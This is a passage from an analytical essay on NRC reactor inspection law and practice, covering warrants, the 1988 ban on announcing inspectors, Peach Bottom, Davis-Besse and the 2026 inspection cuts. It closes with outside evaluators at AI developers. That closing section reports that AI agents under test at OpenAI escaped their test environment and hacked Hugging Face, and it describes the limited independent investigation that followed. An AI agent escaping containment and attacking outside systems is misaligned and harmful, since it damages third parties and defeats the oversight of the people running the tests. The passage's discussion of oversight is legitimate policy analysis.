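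Meanor also had to explain why a warrant would get in the way, and he said that the violations were short-lived and easy to conceal. This was clearly true of some of them, since a worker can take a badge out of his wallet in seconds, and someone can label a drum while the inspector waits at the gate. But the shutdown of the pool was more than a year old, and the proof included an outside laboratory's report. In *Barlow's*, the Court had answered the same argument about speed by saying that an agency can obtain a warrant without telling the owner. Meanor did not explain why that answer would not work for the NRC.

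The exception is also somewhat circular, because the government can reduce an industry's expectation of privacy by regulating it more. The nuclear industry is a poor example of this abuse, since its hazards came before the regulations. But because of the circularity, courts need to test the inspection program itself, not only how heavily the industry is regulated.

### The Burger test and Patel

The Supreme Court set out such a test in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers had entered a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law meant to catch dealers in stolen cars. The owner had neither a license nor the required record of his vehicles, and the officers found stolen ones. The Court upheld the search by six votes to three. It said that a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

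1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to further that scheme.
3. The inspection program is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell the owner that the search is lawful and has a defined scope, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion in time, place and scope.

Junkyards were an unlikely candidate for the exception, and lower courts later applied it widely. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, lists federal appeals court decisions applying it to inspections under the food and drug laws.

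In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court took a narrower view of warrantless inspection. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an operator who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck down the requirement, five votes to four, because hotels could not have a neutral person review the demand before they faced punishment. Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion said that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels, which needed a city license and had to meet sanitary standards, because many other businesses faced similar requirements. The decision further weakens the argument that accepting a license is enough to allow inspection without a warrant.

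Nuclear power is not among the four closely regulated industries the Court identified in *Patel*. In dissent, Justice Scalia replied that the Court had identified only four because it had heard so few cases, and that lower courts had added many more, including pharmacies, nursing homes and rabbit dealers. Some of those additions look doubtful after *Patel*, but the nuclear industry should be among the most secure, because the majority distinguished the four industries from hotels by asking whether the business poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". It would be very odd to hold that a junkyard poses such a risk but a reactor does not.

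### How reactor inspections would fare

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the NRC needs a warrant. It cited section 161(o) approvingly in *Cedar Point*, but that case was about property rights, and *Dewey* mentioned nuclear power only in passing. Meanor's ruling is a single trial judge's decision, which other judges may follow or ignore, and the Appeal Board's decisions do not bind courts.

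Later federal decisions support the NRC indirectly. In *Rushton v. Nebraska Public Power District* (1988), the Eighth Circuit upheld drug and alcohol testing at a nuclear plant, partly because the industry was heavily regulated. That case concerned workers' privacy, not an inspector's entry. In *United States v. Construction Products Research* (1996), the Second Circuit enforced NRC subpoenas against companies linked to Five Star Products, a supplier to nuclear plants. The companies could raise their objections with a judge before handing anything over, so warrantless entry was not at issue.

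A court that applied the *Burger* test to a reactor would readily find the government's interest substantial. With resident inspectors, the NRC would also have a stronger argument that warrantless inspection is necessary than it had at Rockaway. It would be impractical for an inspector who works at a plant every day to apply for a warrant each morning. A judge could issue a warrant for a whole year, but it would only repeat the rule.

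It is harder to judge whether the program is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because residents may look at whatever they choose within the licensed business, at practically any hour. But the Court in *Barlow's* worried about an inspector's power to pick which business to search, and the resident program removes most of that choice because every operating plant has residents. Few inspection programs are as certain or regular. A company with a small materials license that sees an inspector only occasionally, perhaps after a tip, has a somewhat stronger complaint.

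A licensee would have the best chance of success in challenging warrantless inspection of its records. In a footnote to *Barlow's* the Court rejected the Labor Department's claim that its inspectors could read, without a warrant, any record "directly related to the purpose of the inspection", and *Patel* was entirely about records. Section 50.70 covers records too. Test logs and radiation surveys, which the rules require the licensee to keep, easily fall within the exception, since *United States v. Biswell* (1972) treated a gun dealer's business records as open to inspection. It is less clear that the exception covers personnel files or a manager's correspondence.

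The NRC's procedure may protect its warrantless inspections from a challenge under *Patel*. Unlike the hotel operators in that case, a reactor owner can normally demand a hearing before it faces a penalty, as Union Electric did at Callaway. The weak point is Section 223, which makes a willful refusal a crime. A prosecutor who charged a manager for insisting on a warrant, before any judge or tribunal had considered the demand, would give the courts their best reason to apply *Patel* to the nuclear industry.

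## The 1988 ban on announcing an inspector's arrival

Under the 1979 rule a resident inspector could enter a reactor site immediately and without an escort, but nothing prohibited the guard at the gate from telephoning the control room to say that he was coming. The NRC banned such warnings on October 25, 1988, by adding paragraph (b)(4) to Section 50.70. The owner of a power reactor must ensure that its employees and contractors do not announce or otherwise communicate an inspector's arrival or presence to other people at the plant unless the inspector asks them to.

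Unannounced inspection had been one reason for stationing inspectors at plants. In the 1970s the concern was delay at the gate, but by 1987 it was employees telling others at the plant that inspectors were there. The NRC's proposal cited cases in which this had compromised unannounced inspections. According to the NRC's regulatory agenda for the summer of 1988, the rule was meant to let an inspector watch work in progress without the workers having advance notice.

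The NRC approved the start of the rulemaking on August 11, 1987, according to its *Forwards draft documents re proposed policy statement & proposed rule change* (2024), a list of the rulemaking papers. The drafts sent out that September included both a policy statement and a rule. A policy statement sets out what the NRC expects of companies but does not bind them, so the agency could not cite a licensee for ignoring one. The NRC had also issued a policy statement on drug and alcohol abuse at reactors in 1986, and in December 1987 the commissioners asked the staff to write a rule instead. On March 2, 1988 they raised no objection to the proposal on inspectors, which the NRC published on March 18 with a month for comments.

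### What the utilities objected to

On the last day for comments, Jay Silberg of the Washington law firm Shaw, Pittman, Potts & Trowbridge wrote on behalf of twelve companies with operating licenses. They included Union Electric, whose Callaway plant was by then running, and GPU Nuclear, which operated Three Mile Island. He asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal, which he called a "regulatory muzzle" on plant employees. But he also wrote that there could be "no question" that inspectors with site badges should have the same access as regular employees, although utilities had argued over the terms of that access in 1978.

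Silberg gave four examples of what the wording would forbid:

- A resident inspector telephones the security office to ask whether a colleague from the regional office has arrived, and the guard violates the rule by telling him.
- An inspector asks an employee for a piece of information. The employee violates the rule if he explains to the person who has it why he needs it.
- A senior manager asks whether anyone from the NRC is on site, and the staff have to lie to him.
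- The plant's security computer keeps track of everyone inside, including inspectors, so the company would have to reprogram it to keep other staff from seeing their names.

An inspector can solve the first two problems by giving permission, and the NRC would have had little reason to punish anyone over them. Silberg also wrote as if the guard would be the violator, although the duty falls on the company.

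The third example is a real consequence of the rule. The staff could refuse to answer instead of lying, but an employee who refuses only when an inspector is on site reveals that the inspector is there. The company can avoid this only if its staff never say whether an inspector is on site. Silberg thought it wrong to keep the managers responsible for safety uninformed about anything at their plant. The final rule has no exception for managers. An exception would have defeated the rule's purpose, because a manager who knew that an inspector had arrived could easily warn the crews.

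The security computer matters most in an accident, when the company has to account for everyone on site. Silberg cited the NRC's own emergency planning criteria on this point, and the final rule has no emergency exception either. The conflict is probably theoretical, because the NRC already allowed reactor licensees to depart from a license condition in an emergency when immediate action was needed to protect the public, and an inspector in a damaged plant would presumably want the company to know he was there.

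Silberg also objected to the word "ensure". No training program, he wrote, could guarantee that a contractor's employee would never mention having seen an inspector. The word is strict, as he said, since a remark over lunch by one of several hundred workers could put the company in violation. But a duty to take reasonable steps would have been easier to evade. If a guard telephoned the control room, the company could answer that it had trained him not to, and the inspector would have to show that the training was a sham. The NRC kept "ensure" and can decide case by case whether a slip deserves a sanction.

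He also complained that the NRC had not properly described the incidents behind the proposal. This was fair, because the companies could not tell whether the agency wanted to stop loudspeaker announcements or gossip, which would require quite different rules.

Silberg suggested four limits in case the NRC adopted the ban anyway. The ban would cover only deliberate announcements to all or much of the plant, and it would apply to a person only after the inspector had clearly told him to keep quiet. It would exempt conversations between two people and expire after a reasonable time.

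The exemption for private conversations would have ruined the rule, because the most useful warning is a telephone call from the gate to the control room. Requiring an express instruction is more defensible, since employees would have known exactly when the ban applied, but the guard would also have known which visits were meant to be a surprise. Under the final rule, silence is the normal practice, so the guard cannot tell which visits those are. The time limit makes some sense for a visiting inspector whom everyone has seen by the afternoon, but less for a resident, who may want to arrive unnoticed on a Sunday night after two years at the same plant.

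New Hampshire Yankee, which was trying to bring the Seabrook plant into operation, said it understood the NRC's concern but did not think a rule was the right way to deal with it. It supported comments from Yankee Atomic and the industry's Nuclear Management and Resources Council.

The final text adopts none of Silberg's four limits and in substance imposes the duty he described in April. That duty is still in the current Code of Federal Regulations.

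### The limits in the text

The rule is nevertheless narrower than a general ban on announcing inspectors. It applies only to nuclear power reactors, so the operator of a research reactor has no such duty. It covers only inspectors who have authorized access under paragraph (b)(3), so it does not seem to cover an NRC specialist who comes once and needs an escort, though such a visit would be hard to keep secret anyway.

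The ban also concerns communication to "other persons at the facility". Read literally, this wording lets a shift supervisor call the company's head office to report that an inspector has arrived, but it forbids anyone there to pass the news back to the plant.

The paragraph does not mention the inspector's movements inside the plant. But a worker who radios a pump room that the resident inspector is on his way has communicated the inspector's presence, and the NRC would surely treat this as a violation. If the worker says only that the crew should tidy up, a violation would be harder to prove.

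### Peach Bottom

On March 31, 1987, less than five months before the rulemaking began, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The reason the NRC gave for the rule was that employees had warned each other about inspectors, though the timing suggests a connection with Peach Bottom. The NRC learned about the sleeping operators from a tip, not from a spoiled inspection. The case still shows why unannounced visits are useful, since a warning call would give sleeping operators time to wake up before an inspector arrived.

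The NRC's regional office received the information on March 24 (NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). A week later the agency gave the company 36 hours to shut down Unit 3; Unit 2 was already shut for refueling. An NRC spokesman said that night shift operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months (Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*). The NRC also had information that the practice was pervasive, and that shift supervisors and operations department managers knew about it. The agency testified that on at least two occasions three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same time, and that on another several operators were playing video games on a personal computer (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). Operators had also left the control room area unattended at times, according to Stello's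 *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988).

Peach Bottom had had a resident inspector since at least May 1979, but before the tip, NRC inspections had found only one case of an inattentive operator in its control room. At about 6:15 a.m. on June 10, 1985, near the end of the night shift, a regional inspector who had come to watch a leak test on Unit 2 found the operator at the Unit 3 reactor controls sitting with his eyes closed and his head tilted back, apparently asleep. The NRC's inspection report lists the senior resident inspector among those who took part in the follow-up.

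The regional inspector found an operator asleep, which no record would have shown because operators do not log falling asleep. But this could have been an isolated lapse. To learn whether it was a habit, the NRC would have needed to keep returning at that hour without warning. A ban on announcing inspectors has no effect on a shift they rarely visit. NRC staff had rejected round-the-clock inspection in the 1970s, partly because they doubted that good inspectors would put up with the quiet nights. They do not seem to have considered how those nights would affect the operators, who had to stay alert.

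Inspectors did sometimes visit Peach Bottom at night, and the company's staff made allegations about them too. *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Russell, 1987) forwarded two of these to the agency's internal auditors in May 1987. In the first, a radiation technician told the company's investigators that two NRC inspectors were socializing with the operators during a night shift that March. In the second, as the NRC recorded it, a reactor operator had to wake an inspector in the control room twice in one shift. The allegations are weak evidence of misconduct, because the second was hearsay from another employee and the company had an obvious interest in embarrassing the agency that had just closed its plant. If the first was true, however, the inspectors arrived without difficulty and stayed for some time, but learned little because the operators were awake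 and socializing with them.

In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, an amount it could reach only by counting several violations or days. It also fined 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, the first time it had fined individual operators (Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*). The agency told the company that every level of plant management knew or should have known that operators were sleeping on the job.

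The shutdown cost far more than the fine. The commissioners did not vote to let the plant restart until April 1989, and by then the company had spent about $250 million on plant changes, replacement power and its share of the fine. The NRC had threatened to suspend construction at Callaway but let the work continue during the appeal, whereas at Peach Bottom it shut down a running reactor a week after a tip, before any hearing. A licensee that kept inspectors out of a control room would have to expect a similar shutdown, although the NRC did not shut down Peach Bottom for refusing entry to inspectors.

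The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* compares the shutdown with a 2007 case of sleeping staff, which the NRC treated much more leniently for no reason the organization could find.

### Enforcement from day to day

Most violations of the access and no-warning duties are likely to be small, such as a guard taking too long to check a badge or a worker mentioning an inspector over the radio. Under its Enforcement Policy, the NRC normally sorts violations into four severity levels, with Level IV the least serious. The NRC (1995) revised the policy so that Level IV violations do not lead to fines.

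If the NRC classifies a single careless warning as a Level IV violation, the company receives a written notice and must correct the problem, but it pays no fine. That seems proportionate for a slip, and it answers much of Silberg's complaint that "ensure" demanded perfection. It would be far too mild for a manager who told the guards to call ahead when an inspector arrived. The enforcement policy lets the NRC raise the severity level when a violation is willful, and the Justice Department could also prosecute the manager.

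The larger difficulty is detecting violations. A delay at the gate leaves evidence, because the inspector knows how long he waited and the security computer records when employees passed through the same turnstile. The NRC can therefore make the comparison with regular employees in paragraph (b)(3). A private warning normally leaves no record. If the inspector finds an unusually well-prepared crew, he cannot tell whether someone warned them. He is most likely to catch a warning if he hears it himself, so the rule works best against people who give warnings carelessly.

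Federal law also makes it a crime to give advance notice of a mine inspection, punishable by up to six months in prison. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal investigators found that the company had regularly warned people underground when inspectors arrived, which gave them time to hide or fix hazards. The mine's head of security had told investigators that company policy forbade such warnings, but guards testified that he had instructed them to announce inspectors over the radio. A jury convicted him in 2011 of lying to investigators and trying to have records destroyed, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Although the guards gave the warnings over an open radio channel, the practice led to prosecutions only after the explosion.

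An inspector can limit advance warning of his visits by varying his hours and going straight from the gate to the place he wants to see. A resident inspector has the added advantage of often being inside the plant already. A guard who notices him come in at eight in the morning does not see him leave his office at two in the afternoon to watch a pump test.

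## Davis-Besse, 2002: what resident inspectors missed

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel cap of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had probably gone on for several years. The NRC had at least one resident inspector at the plant all that time, with the access that Section 50.70 guarantees. The residents knew of several signs of a leak, and two years before the discovery the senior resident had learned of acid on the cap.

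### The cavity

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor, which keeps its cooling water liquid at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. A steel cap closes the top of the vessel that holds the fuel. The cap is 18 feet across, more than six inches thick, and weighs 80 tons. About 69 tubes, called nozzles, pass through it to let in the control rods. The operators also control the reaction by dissolving boric acid in the water, since boron absorbs neutrons.

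If a nozzle cracks, water leaks onto the top of the cap and flashes into steam, leaving boric acid behind. The industry and the NRC expected the acid to dry into crystals, which do little harm. But tests had shown that boric acid in solution could corrode steel at about four inches a year, from leaks too small for a plant's instruments to measure. Few people at the NRC knew of those tests. In 1993 the agency had agreed with the industry that plant staff checking for leaks would notice any corrosion of the cap well before it became dangerous.

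By late 2001 other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer had found cracked nozzles, and the NRC had asked for inspections by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, obtained a delay and shut the reactor down in February 2002. Its contractor found cracks in several nozzles and began to cut away the damaged parts. As the cutting machine came out of nozzle 3, the nozzle tipped to one side, although about six and a half inches of steel should have held it in place.

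Workers found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches around the nozzle that reached the stainless steel lining. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002) dates the discovery to March 5. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) dates it to March 7 and compares the cavity to a pineapple. The lining was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to hold pressure. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way, the reactor would have lost its cooling water, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed.

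GAO called the cavity in the reactor vessel head the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island, and the reactor stayed shut for two years. Nobody had been looking for a cavity, and *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary for the Department of Energy, attributes the discovery to chance.

### Signs of a leak

The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It found that nobody had prevented it because the industry and the agency had not learned enough from earlier leaks, FirstEnergy had not given safety problems the attention they needed, and the NRC had not put together what it already knew about the plant. The task force did not list lack of access as a reason.

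The residents knew of most of the signs:

- Water was escaping from the reactor's cooling system, and the company could not find the source. From May 1999 the leak ran at 0.1 to 0.3 gallons a minute, compared with a normal rate of less than 0.1. The license allowed one gallon.
- Boric acid clogged the air coolers inside the containment building, so workers had to clean them 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002 while the reactor was running.
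- The filters on the radiation monitors had once lasted a month. Workers now changed them as often as every day, and from May 1999 the filters collected a reddish-brown material. A laboratory identified it as rust and thought it had probably come from a very small steam leak.
- Workers found boric acid on the cap during the refueling outages of 1996, 1998 and 2000.

Each sign had a plausible explanation. FirstEnergy blamed the acid on leaking safety valves and on bolted joints above the cap, which had leaked before. It kept blaming the joints even after inspecting them in 1999 and finding no leaks. The residents wrote about the leakage in five consecutive inspection reports that year. In the last one, they noted that the source of the rust was still unknown and that the company planned a thorough search at the next outage, in spring 2000. The company seems to have done only its routine checks,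 and the NRC did not follow up.

At the start of that outage, the company's staff filed a condition report, the internal form a plant uses to log a problem. They described red-brown acid that had run out through openings at the edge of the cap, estimated the amount at 15 gallons, and attached photographs.

The senior resident inspector, who usually read condition reports every day, told the task force that he had known about acid on the cap. He remembered an insignificant amount of white crystals and was not sure which report he had read. He did not look into it or tell his supervisor. His memory is hard to reconcile with a photograph in GAO's report of rust and acid on the cap, which was shown to the resident inspector during the outage, according to its caption.

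His confidence came from a case a year earlier, when boric acid had corroded three of the eight nuts on a valve at the plant. He carried out the NRC's special inspection alone and came away with a good opinion of the company's corrosion control program and the corrections it promised. The NRC cited the company in August 1999 but never checked whether it had made those corrections. Some of the staff who later dealt with the cap had not received the promised training.

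The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, separately examined the 2000 outage. *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004), a reply from the agency's management, reports his finding that both residents, and perhaps a visiting inspector, had read the condition report. None of them saw what it meant, and the residents did not send it to the regional office.

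The Inspector General, Hubert Bell, put more of the blame on the people above the resident inspectors. NRC headquarters had written to every plant about boric acid corrosion and cracked nozzles but had not worked those warnings into its inspection program. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, argued that better-informed inspectors would have recognized the significance of the report and told the region about it. He is probably right about their training, since every inspector the task force interviewed said he had received none on boric acid corrosion. But an inspector needs no special knowledge to see that red-brown acid on a steel cap might contain rust, and the residents already knew that something inside the building was rusting.

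Other information left the plant but had no effect. Bell wrote that a resident had reported adverse conditions to his manager in the regional office, who did not pass them on. But the manager's daily logbook mentioned the clogged coolers and filters many times over three years, and he told the task force that he normally raised such matters at the region's daily staff meeting. Most of the senior managers did not remember hearing about these problems.

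### Staffing and instructions

The NRC gave Davis-Besse little attention because it considered the plant well run. From November 1998 to October 1999, the plant had only one resident inspector. The senior resident had moved to another site, and the region took a long time to replace him, eventually promoting the remaining resident. In 1999, when the leakage symptoms were at their worst, inspectors spent 1,422 hours on the plant, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's single-reactor sites.

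The regional office was also short-staffed. The engineer's post that supported the branch chief was vacant for most of the year before June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000, including during both refueling outages. During the first vacancy, the branch chief was also overseeing Clinton, an Illinois plant that had been shut down since 1996 over its safety performance.

More inspection hours would have helped only if the inspectors had spent them on problems such as boric acid corrosion. In 1991 the NRC wrote a procedure for inspecting boric acid programs. It originally meant inspectors to use the procedure at every second refueling outage but made it optional instead. In ten years inspectors used it at only 15 reactors, and the senior resident did not use it when he investigated the corroded valve. The agency canceled it for lack of use in September 2001, less than six months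 before the cavity was discovered.

The agency had also changed its whole inspection program in April 2000, while Davis-Besse was refueling. Under the new program, the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC rates each problem its inspectors find by its importance to safety and sends more inspectors to plants with poor results. The old instructions for examining reactor components had told inspectors to watch for boric acid and rust as they walked through the plant, but the new ones left this out. One resident told the task force that he had not thought the clogged filters or the cap were within the new program's scope. The task force disagreed but acknowledged that the program could give that impression.

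The General Accounting Office had warned in 1979 that prescribed procedures left resident inspectors too little time to look for significant problems. The residents at Davis-Besse noticed the symptoms anyway and recorded some of them, but no instruction or supervisor told them to find the cause.

### The delay of the shutdown

The NRC also failed to use its right to see the plant's records. In autumn 2001, when FirstEnergy asked to keep the plant running past the end of the year, NRC staff were ready to order it to close. The company tried to reassure them with still pictures of clean nozzles. It said that acid hid some other nozzles, but did not say how much acid there was or that it was red-brown.

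The company had videotapes from April 2000 that showed heavy deposits on the cap. Under Section 50.70, a resident could have asked for the tapes and watched them the same day. According to the NRC's task force, the staff making the decision never saw the footage. The company's inspection of the cap was the best evidence available, but the agency relied on the company's summary of it.

The staff accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002. According to the trade magazine ENR, the Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the staff had agreed largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the company. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading."

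GAO did not settle the question of motive, but it found that the NRC had no guidance for such a decision, had not properly documented its reasons and had underestimated the risk. Even the NRC's low estimate exceeded the level of risk it generally accepted. Both residents had read the condition report but said nothing about it, so the NRC made its decision without it.

### Too close to the plant

A House committee and the General Accounting Office had worried in the 1970s that residents would lose their objectivity. A resident could go easy on a plant's managers without being dishonest, because he depends on them for explanations. The NRC still relies on rotation and on visits by regional inspectors to prevent this, although it has raised the limit on a resident's stay to seven years, from an earlier limit of three to five. It also stations more than one resident at each site and expects senior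 regional managers to visit, partly to check that the residents are still objective.

The task force did not accuse the Davis-Besse residents of being too friendly with the company, and there is some evidence that they were not. In December 1998, for example, a resident asked why the company did not plan to remove the insulation around a leaking valve to check for corrosion. The company then removed it and found a second leak that went three-quarters of the way around a joint. But the summary of the NRC's inspection report praised the company's efforts and left out that an inspector had prompted them. The NRC used such summaries to rate plants.

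Nearly everyone the task force interviewed in the regional office shared the residents' good opinion of Davis-Besse, as did the headquarters staff responsible for the plant's license. An inspector can pick up a flattering view of a plant from his own agency as well as from the plant's managers, and limits on the length of his assignment do not prevent that.

The NRC's other safeguards did not work well at Davis-Besse. The plant had two residents during the 2000 outage, but they had similar training and both missed the significance of the same report. A visiting inspector watched tests on the cap in the same week that the company filmed the acid on it, and he later could not recall seeing any. In February 2001 a regional team came to check how the company dealt with its own problems. The team picked its sample from a list of one-line summaries. The line for the condition report mentioned a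 boric acid leak but not the color, the quantity or the photographs, and the team chose other items.

Senior regional managers rarely visited Davis-Besse. None went in 1998, and between July 1999 and February 2002 no senior manager came from the division that supervised the residents, although its director or deputy was supposed to visit every two years. The regional administrator and a manager from another division each visited twice in that period.

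Rotation may have made the problem harder to detect. The damage developed over several years, and the evidence came in pieces from different outages. A new inspector who sees a filter being changed every week may assume that it always has been. The project managers at headquarters turned over even faster. Nine were responsible for the plant between 1990 and 2001, and only one of those the task force interviewed remembered discussions of the leakage. The residents and project managers at Davis-Besse did not necessarily move because of a rule about objectivity, but any rule that moves people has the same drawback. The NRC could reduce it by requiring inspectors to leave their successors a written record of unexplained problems.

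NRC managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the agency's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Collins reported that residents would now report on trends at their plant twice a year, and that inspectors would examine three to six of a company's problems in depth each year, in addition to the periodic team inspection. The NRC also trained inspectors on boric acid and ordered companies to examine their reactor caps. Bell thought these measures addressed acid and corrosion but not the failure to communicate inside the agency.

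GAO made a similar complaint and recommended that the NRC find better ways to identify early signs of trouble and write guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down. The agency rejected both recommendations. It is hard to tell whether the changes it did make have worked. Another cavity would show that they had failed, but if none appears, the reason could also be the new caps and better examinations that companies have paid for since.

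### Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 inspection cuts

In 2026, plants usually had two resident inspectors, the same number Davis-Besse was supposed to have in 1999. The pressure was on other parts of the inspection program.

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. It told the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, to set deadlines for licensing decisions, and to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens. An earlier order had given the White House budget office a say over the agency's rules. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* argues that these orders have steadily taken away the NRC's independence. The agency has also lost staff through early retirements.

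In March 2026 CNN's Ella Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, reported on an internal NRC document that proposed to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent. The cuts would vary by subject:

| Type of inspection | Proposed cut in hours |
|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | 56% |
| Security | 48% |
| Radiation protection | 38% |
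| Reactor safety | 30% |

Officials said the cuts would not affect resident inspectors. It is unclear how this fits with a 30 percent cut in reactor safety hours, because residents do many of those inspections. The officials may have meant that every plant would keep its two residents, who would have fewer prescribed inspections. Many residents have complained about prescribed inspections, so this could be an improvement if they were free to use the time to pursue what they had noticed. If the residents' hours stay the same instead, the visiting inspectors' hours would have to fall by more than 40 percent to reach the overall 30 percent cut. The visiting inspectors are one of the NRC's main safeguards against residents who grow too close to a plant.

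Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, defended the proposal in a video for staff. He said companies now ran their security, radiation and emergency programs well, so inspections of those programs "don't yield a lot of findings." An NRC spokesman, Scott Burnell, said that inspections had averaged more than 1,900 hours a year since 2018 while safety had steadily improved, and that the agency could adjust the hours later based on performance.

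Groom's argument is reasonable but incomplete. An agency with limited staff should send them where they find problems, and nobody would have found the cavity by inspecting emergency drills. But a lack of findings is weak evidence that a plant is safe. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC made many minor findings at Davis-Besse before 2002, and none concerned the leak or boric acid. The plant also got fewer inspections because of its good record, which made it less likely that anyone would correct that record. Burnell's plan to adjust hours according to performance would have the same weakness if the agency measured performance mainly by inspection findings.

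The size of the cut is also a concern. If Burnell's figure of 1,900 hours is an average per plant, as it seems to be, a 40 percent cut would leave about 1,140. Davis-Besse got 1,422 in 1999, the year the task force singled out for too little inspection. The two figures may not count the same activities, so the comparison is rough.

An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. The employee said fewer inspection hours would mean overlooked problems and more departures, though probably not another major accident. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, said a reduction was not wrong in itself but the agency had to evaluate its effects. Allison MacFarlane, a former chair, was more worried about independence. She pointed to Japan, where regulators had let the owner of the Fukushima plant largely inspect itself before the 2011 meltdowns.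 Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the president's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC."

When Nilsen wrote about the cuts, the five commissioners still had to approve them. The NRC sets inspection hours in its internal manual, not by rule, so it does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments as it did for the office rule in 1978. Outsiders can follow the rest of the overhaul much more easily. On September 3, 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* counted eight proposals open for comment in July and August alone. The group, which supports new reactors, also asked the NRC to publish its staff's papers to the commissioners and the commissioners' votes. Those documents would reveal decisions like the one on inspection hours.

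*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a further proposal that would change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping. None of the proposal's main changes concerns inspection hours, but inspectors' right to read a company's records could become less useful if the company keeps fewer of them. Most of the evidence at Davis-Besse was in logs, laboratory results and condition reports.

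None of this requires any change to Section 50.70. The section puts duties on the company, but it does not oblige the NRC to ask for an office, send anyone or read what the company hands over. The Atomic Energy Act does not oblige the NRC to do these things either, and unlike the mine safety law, it sets no minimum number of inspections. Congress would have to act before mine inspections could fall below their minimum, whereas the NRC's commissioners can cut its inspections by a vote.

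## How outsiders get into AI developers in 2026

The NRC can station inspectors at a reactor because nobody may run one without its license. No American company needs a federal license to train an AI model, so no agency can require office space for inspectors as a condition of a license. The outsiders who worked inside American AI developers in 2026 came mostly from small nonprofits and were there with the companies' permission. In the European Union, the Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

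Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have used outside evaluators for years. Until recently, these evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company, with continuing access to its systems and staff.

### Investigations by invitation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a trial for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. The access included raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

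In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI then let three researchers from nonprofits into its San Francisco offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent six days there. OpenAI first allowed them two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Six days is about as long as an NRC regional inspector spent at one reactor in a month in the mid-1970s.

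The Indian Express reports in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that OpenAI dictated the terms and confined the researchers to the week of the attack, although the agents' activity had lasted two months. Wijk and colleagues give their scope as June 26 to July 13, about two and a half weeks. Both periods leave out most of the two months.

The researchers could publish, and their 91-page account was more detailed than OpenAI's. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That is good evidence that the company did not censor them, but their statement covers only what they saw. They also had too much material to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Wijk told the newspaper that these agents were "very credulous"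 about the reasoning of the agents they were studying.

METR afterward set out what a proper investigation would need to establish, including which training runs had encouraged the behavior and whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought such an investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

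### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models and committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" (Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match him.

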